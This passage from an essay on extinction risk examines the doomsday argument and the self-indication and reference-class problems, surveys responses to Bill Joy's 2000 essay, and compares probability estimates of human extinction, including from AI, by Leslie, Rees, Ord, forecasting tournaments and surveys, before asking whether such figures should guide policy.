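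Olum is willing to side with the philosopher, at least if the two theories were equally plausible beforehand. He also suggests that perhaps a theory should start with less credibility in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, just as a stranger's promise to repay your dollar becomes less believable as the promised sum grows. The physicists would then still need their experiment. But if people applied the same discount to Doom Delayed, which also involves very many observers, they would divide its odds by 100 and the doomsday shift would return. Olum needs a reason to discount large universes without discounting large human futures.

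The dispute has moved little since. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, rejected Olum's defence and maintained that one can consistently reject the doomsday argument too. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that anyone who gives up the assumption must accept the doomsday argument along with even stranger conclusions, and that the presumptuous philosopher is not a convincing reason to give it up. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, offered a version of the doomsday argument that is supposed to work with or without self-indication, because a preference for more observers in the universe as a whole need not favour more of them in any one place. He estimated the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2 percent a year for the coming century, or some 18 percent in all, well above the 7 percent a century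 implied by the figure Joy quoted.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) attempts a middle way that also keeps the doomsday shift. It multiplies the chance that a person exactly like you exists by the chance of being that person among everyone who exists. When you don't know your birth rank, a larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second by the same factor, so the presumptuous philosopher has no reason to favour theories with more people. When you do know your birth rank, only one place in history could be yours. Trillions of later people don't make it more likely that somebody fills that place, but they still lower the second probability, so the shift towards Doom Soon remains.

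They describe its effect as mild, but that depends on which totals are compared. For totals of 100 billion and 10 trillion, the factor is still 100. A supporter of self-indication will also object to the second probability, because it is the self-sampling assumption again. But their work makes it harder to say that the only two choices are to avoid the doomsday argument or to avoid the presumptuous philosopher, each with its own drawback. A fairly natural rule avoids the philosopher, though it requires taking Carter's argument seriously.

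### Who belongs in the urn?

Even someone who accepts self-sampling has to decide which observers to include, which is called the reference class problem. Leslie thought that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". In his view, people could count three-armed or godlike descendants as human or leave them out, depending on which descendants they were asking about, provided that they adjusted their priors to match.

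Bostrom showed that the choice of class does matter. One possible class is the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. If this class dies out exactly when humanity does, and everyone born from now on learns this fact, it will have about 50 billion members on Doom Soon and about 9.95 trillion on Doom Delayed. The likelihood ratio is then 199 instead of 100, which raises a prior of 5 percent to 91 percent instead of 84. Because this class and humanity end together, the question is the same for both, and so is the prior. Adjusting the prior until the answers agree would mean choosing it to fit the conclusion.

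It is harder to decide where the class ends than where it begins. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, and if the results do not count as human, Doom Soon could come true without anybody dying. Bostrom lists this among the possible conclusions of the argument, alongside extinction and a falling population. Leslie saw little chance of such a change in the next few centuries, but Bostrom replied that many people who had studied the matter expected machines with human-level thought before 2050.

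Brewer and colleagues argue that the problem is only apparent, as long as the class is large enough for the question. A wider class, such as the genus *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens*, adds another unknown, our species' share of that class. They think that people who account for this share will reach the same substantive conclusions. This works if beliefs about the share do not depend on how many humans there will be, but often they should. Suppose we knew of a quadrillion observers on other planets and counted them too. The total would be almost the same whether humanity ended at 100 billion or at 10 trillion, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1.01, and a prior of 5 percent would stay at about 5 percent.

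Bostrom gets a similar result for a universe in which we know how many civilizations stay small and how many grow large. If we don't know, the shift returns, because our early position then suggests that most civilizations end early. So the size of Leslie's correction depends partly on how long alien civilizations last, and we have no data on that.

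## How have others judged Joy's figure and estimates like it?

The technologists who answered Joy in 2000 mostly criticized his forecast or his remedy and did not address Leslie's 30 percent. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Tihamer Toth-Fejel (2000) reprinted the essay with his objections inserted every few paragraphs, but he did not comment on Leslie's or Kurzweil's estimates. He expected people to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes", which is optimistic only about avoiding extinction. He thought grey goo was much harder to make than people had first imagined, because nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half century since John von Neumann described one.

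Max More, a philosopher who promoted using technology to enhance human beings, came closer to discussing the number. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he wrote that Joy "assigns a high probability" to extinction unless people relinquish certain technologies. He compared this reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal damnation. More thought Joy had biased his argument in the same way, by making relinquishment seem effective and the sacrifice small.

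More was slightly wrong to describe Leslie's 30 percent as the risk without relinquishment, because it already allowed for whatever precautions people might take. The comparison with Pascal is also a little unfair, because the Wager is most suspicious when the probability is tiny, and 30 percent isn't. But More was right that Joy needed a second probability, the chance that relinquishment would work, which More put at "practically zero". If that chance were one in a thousand, trying to eliminate a 30 percent risk would reduce the risk by only 0.03 percentage points. More also expected a partial ban to increase the danger by disarming the responsible. His disagreement with Joy was partly about values, which no estimate of the risk could settle, since he said he might reject relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate.

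### Was Joy too confident about disaster?

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, attacked the forecast in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They complained that futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. People in the 1950s had seen plans for nuclear generators and predicted a reactor in every home. Brown and Duguid thought Joy was doing the same when he went from molecules that copy themselves to a robot species. They said he had left out the governments, courts and consumers who would get in the way, as they had recently done with genetically modified crops.

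Brown and Duguid went further in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), suggesting that the distance from the current threat to the destruction of all society might be like the gap "between one million and infinity". Taken literally, this would make the destruction of society impossible, but they also insisted that the threats were real. Their only numerical evidence was a poll at a robotics conference at MIT, where experts rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five. The collective answer was zero. These ratings were not probabilities, and the poll covered only one of Joy's three technologies. Brown and Duguid's confidence about robots also rested partly on the machines' inability to learn or hold a proper conversation, an argument that is much weaker now.

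Brown and Duguid's better argument was that warnings can prevent the disasters they predict. They credited Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells with helping to avert the futures they feared. If Joy's essay had the same effect, humanity's survival would not show that he had exaggerated. But they also pointed out that exaggerated threats do harm, as when Malthus's forecast helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century England.

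Other critics made briefer versions of the complaint about forecasting. Woudhuysen (2000), in *Tidings of Joy (NOT)*, accused Joy of assuming that whatever is possible will happen, and of ignoring the labour and money needed to make it happen. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, said that people can't decide even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance. Dertouzos's objection is fair when applied to relinquishment but weaker against an estimate of extinction, because determining whether humanity has died out doesn't require weighing costs and benefits.

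Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff (2000), who reported on Joy's essay for the New York Times, that people had made apocalyptic predictions "constantly for as long as there has been technology". The failure of those predictions is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of extinction. Joy told Markoff that a technological species could survive, "but not without additional care".

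Gregg Easterbrook, a journalist whom Joy had cited in the essay, called the chance of a runaway error with engineered crops "extremely slight" in a letter printed in Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000). He argued that competitors always bring a newly dominant species back into balance. But he mostly agreed with Joy about artificial life and the engineering of people.

Joy had used Kurzweil's estimate alongside Leslie's. In *Promise + Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), Kurzweil wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers were not feasible. He neither repeated nor revised his estimate of a "better than even chance", but he disagreed with Joy about how broad relinquishment should be. He favoured defensive technology and narrow bans, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He cited computer viruses as an encouraging precedent, estimating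 their damage at less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

Joy objected to relying on defences, telling Walker that a defence "has to be perfect" because it must stop every engineered virus, including unknown ones. The arithmetic partly supports him. If a defence stops 99 percent of attacks and faces 100 independent attacks, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will get through. But one successful attack would not necessarily kill everybody, so this is a better argument for expecting a terrible epidemic than for expecting extinction.

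In 2003, Joy told Reiss that very few of the criticisms had been "well-considered", and that the most interesting ones were about what needed to be done. None of these critics had offered a rival estimate of the chance of extinction.

### Leslie beside Bostrom and Rees

In a 2006 article carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Nick Bostrom wrote that, according to Leslie, the risk of extinction over the next five hundred years "exceeds 30%". Bostrom included the time horizon that Joy had left out but, like Joy, omitted Leslie's qualifiers "inclined to say" and "perhaps".

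Bostrom cited two other estimates alongside it. The astronomer Martin Rees had given "our present civilization on Earth" no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. Bostrom had argued in 2001 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent. He defined existential disaster as either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which could include survival under a world dictatorship. He did not repeat a time horizon for his own figure.

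Rees's 50 percent refers to the collapse of civilisation, which could leave millions of survivors, so it doesn't show that he was the gloomiest of the three. If one collapse in ten led to extinction, his figure would imply a 5 percent risk of extinction this century from that cause, slightly less than the 7 percent a century implied by Leslie's estimate. If half of all collapses did, it would imply 25 percent. We can't compare the two men without knowing how likely Rees thought it was that a collapse would lead to extinction, and he doesn't give that probability in the quotation.

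Bostrom admitted that such estimates involve "a large helping of subjective judgment", and that people who think the risk is large are more likely to write books about it. He still took some comfort from the fact that everybody who had seriously studied the issue considered the risks substantial, though the bias he had just described could produce that agreement. He argued that even if the risk were only 1 percent, it would deserve attention, given the stakes.

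### Newer estimates

In his 2020 book The Precipice, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by artificial intelligence at about one in ten. Like Bostrom, he counted permanent ruin as well as extinction. Ord gave a separate figure for each main danger, as Bracewell had wanted Leslie to do, but each figure was still his personal judgement.

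The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to improve on this by having participants debate their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median final estimate was 6 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The groups still disagreed after months of argument. *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post about the lack of a reliable estimate, reports that its writer had a much higher number for AI than the specialists and did not change it after reading theirs.

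Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5 percent, but a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2 percent. The question specified no period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for the next hundred years. The means are close, so either the researchers expected nearly all the danger to fall within the century, or they paid little attention to the period.

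Some evidence points to the second explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' median date for advanced AI moved by more than 69 years when surveys described it in different words. The choice of people also matters. When organisers asked the audience at a Harvard event nearly the same question about extinction, the mean answer before the discussion was 50.5 percent. The audience was not a random sample, because its members had chosen to attend a discussion of the danger.

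In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reported how 241 language models answered the researchers' question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers varied far less than those of human experts, but this is probably poor evidence of accuracy. The models were trained on many of the same texts, including some that quote these estimates, so 241 answers may contain little more information than a few.

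The differences in outcome and period are easier to see together:

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Extinction | Five centuries | At least 30% |
| Rees | End of present civilisation | This century | At least 50% |
| Ord | Extinction or permanent ruin | 100 years | About 17% |
| Tournament specialists | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% |
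| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment by AI | None given | 5% (median) |

The specialists' 6 percent over 78 years is almost the same annual risk as Leslie's 30 percent over five centuries, though it looks much more optimistic. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). That number sounds lower than Leslie's but implies a far higher risk per decade, since Leslie's estimate, spread evenly, comes to about 0.7 percent a decade. If a risk of 10 percent a decade continued for five centuries, humanity would have about one chance in 200 of surviving.

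In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He gave no percentage, but he did indicate a period, which Joy had not. One listener may take "meaningful" to mean 5 percent and another 40, and "the very near term" could be one year or ten. He was also describing a loss of control over AI, which people could survive, whereas Joy's figure was for extinction.

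### Should these numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI are too weakly supported for governments to rely on. Forecasters usually rely on at least one of three things: a reference class (a collection of similar past cases), a tested model of how the event comes about, or a record of getting comparable forecasts right. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids because impacts have left evidence. Bostrom writes in his article that asteroids big enough to threaten extinction hit the Earth less than once in 500,000 years, which makes the risk over Leslie's five centuries less than 0.1 percent. Nobody has comparable evidence about hostile machines or engineered plagues.

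The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025, and found that specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer 3 percent to 0.38 percent. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that might not have settled which estimate to prefer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats the relation between short-range and medium-range accuracy as an open question, and extinction is a much longer-range forecast than either.

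Defenders of the estimates accept much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that nobody knows an objective probability of doom and that people use "doom" for different outcomes, but it still regards experts' subjective estimates as important inputs to policy. Bostrom defends using such estimates because people have to base decisions on what they know at the time. A government that leaves a technology alone is also acting on a view of the odds, even if it never states that view.

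Suppose, for example, that a ban on several technologies in 2000 would have caused 60 million deaths by preventing the development of new medicines, and would have had a one in ten chance of preventing human extinction if extinction was otherwise coming. With six billion people alive, the ban would have prevented more deaths than it caused, on average, only if the risk of extinction was above 10 percent. Anyone who rejected the ban because it would cause more deaths than it prevented would be assuming that the risk was lower than that, and stating the number would at least let other people dispute it.

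In this example, a government that mistakenly applied Leslie's 30 percent to the next fifty years would adopt the ban, although his actual estimate for that period, about 3.5 percent, is too low to justify it. Counting all the people who would never be born lowers the threshold enormously, but then almost any risk justifies almost any sacrifice, and More's comparison with Pascal becomes apt.

Some policies can be justified without an accurate estimate. Bostrom pointed out that defences against engineered germs would also be useful in natural pandemics, so they could be worth funding even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Relinquishment is harder to justify without one, because it requires large sacrifices and its main benefit is avoiding disasters that may never happen.

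People who want restrictions on AI still use individual estimates much as Joy did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites two in support of its proposed treaty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither quotation has a time horizon, and either outcome could fall short of extinction. Proposing such restrictions has become less unusual than it was in 2000. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

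Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply fully to Leslie. He had no earlier extinctions of technological species to count, no tested model for most of his dangers, and no record of forecasting such things. The doomsday argument could not make up for this, because it only revises a prior probability. The defenders' case supports Leslie's estimate much more strongly than Joy's. Leslie named an outcome and a period, and Bracewell was able to challenge the result, but readers of Wired could not properly challenge Joy's estimate without knowing what period it covered.
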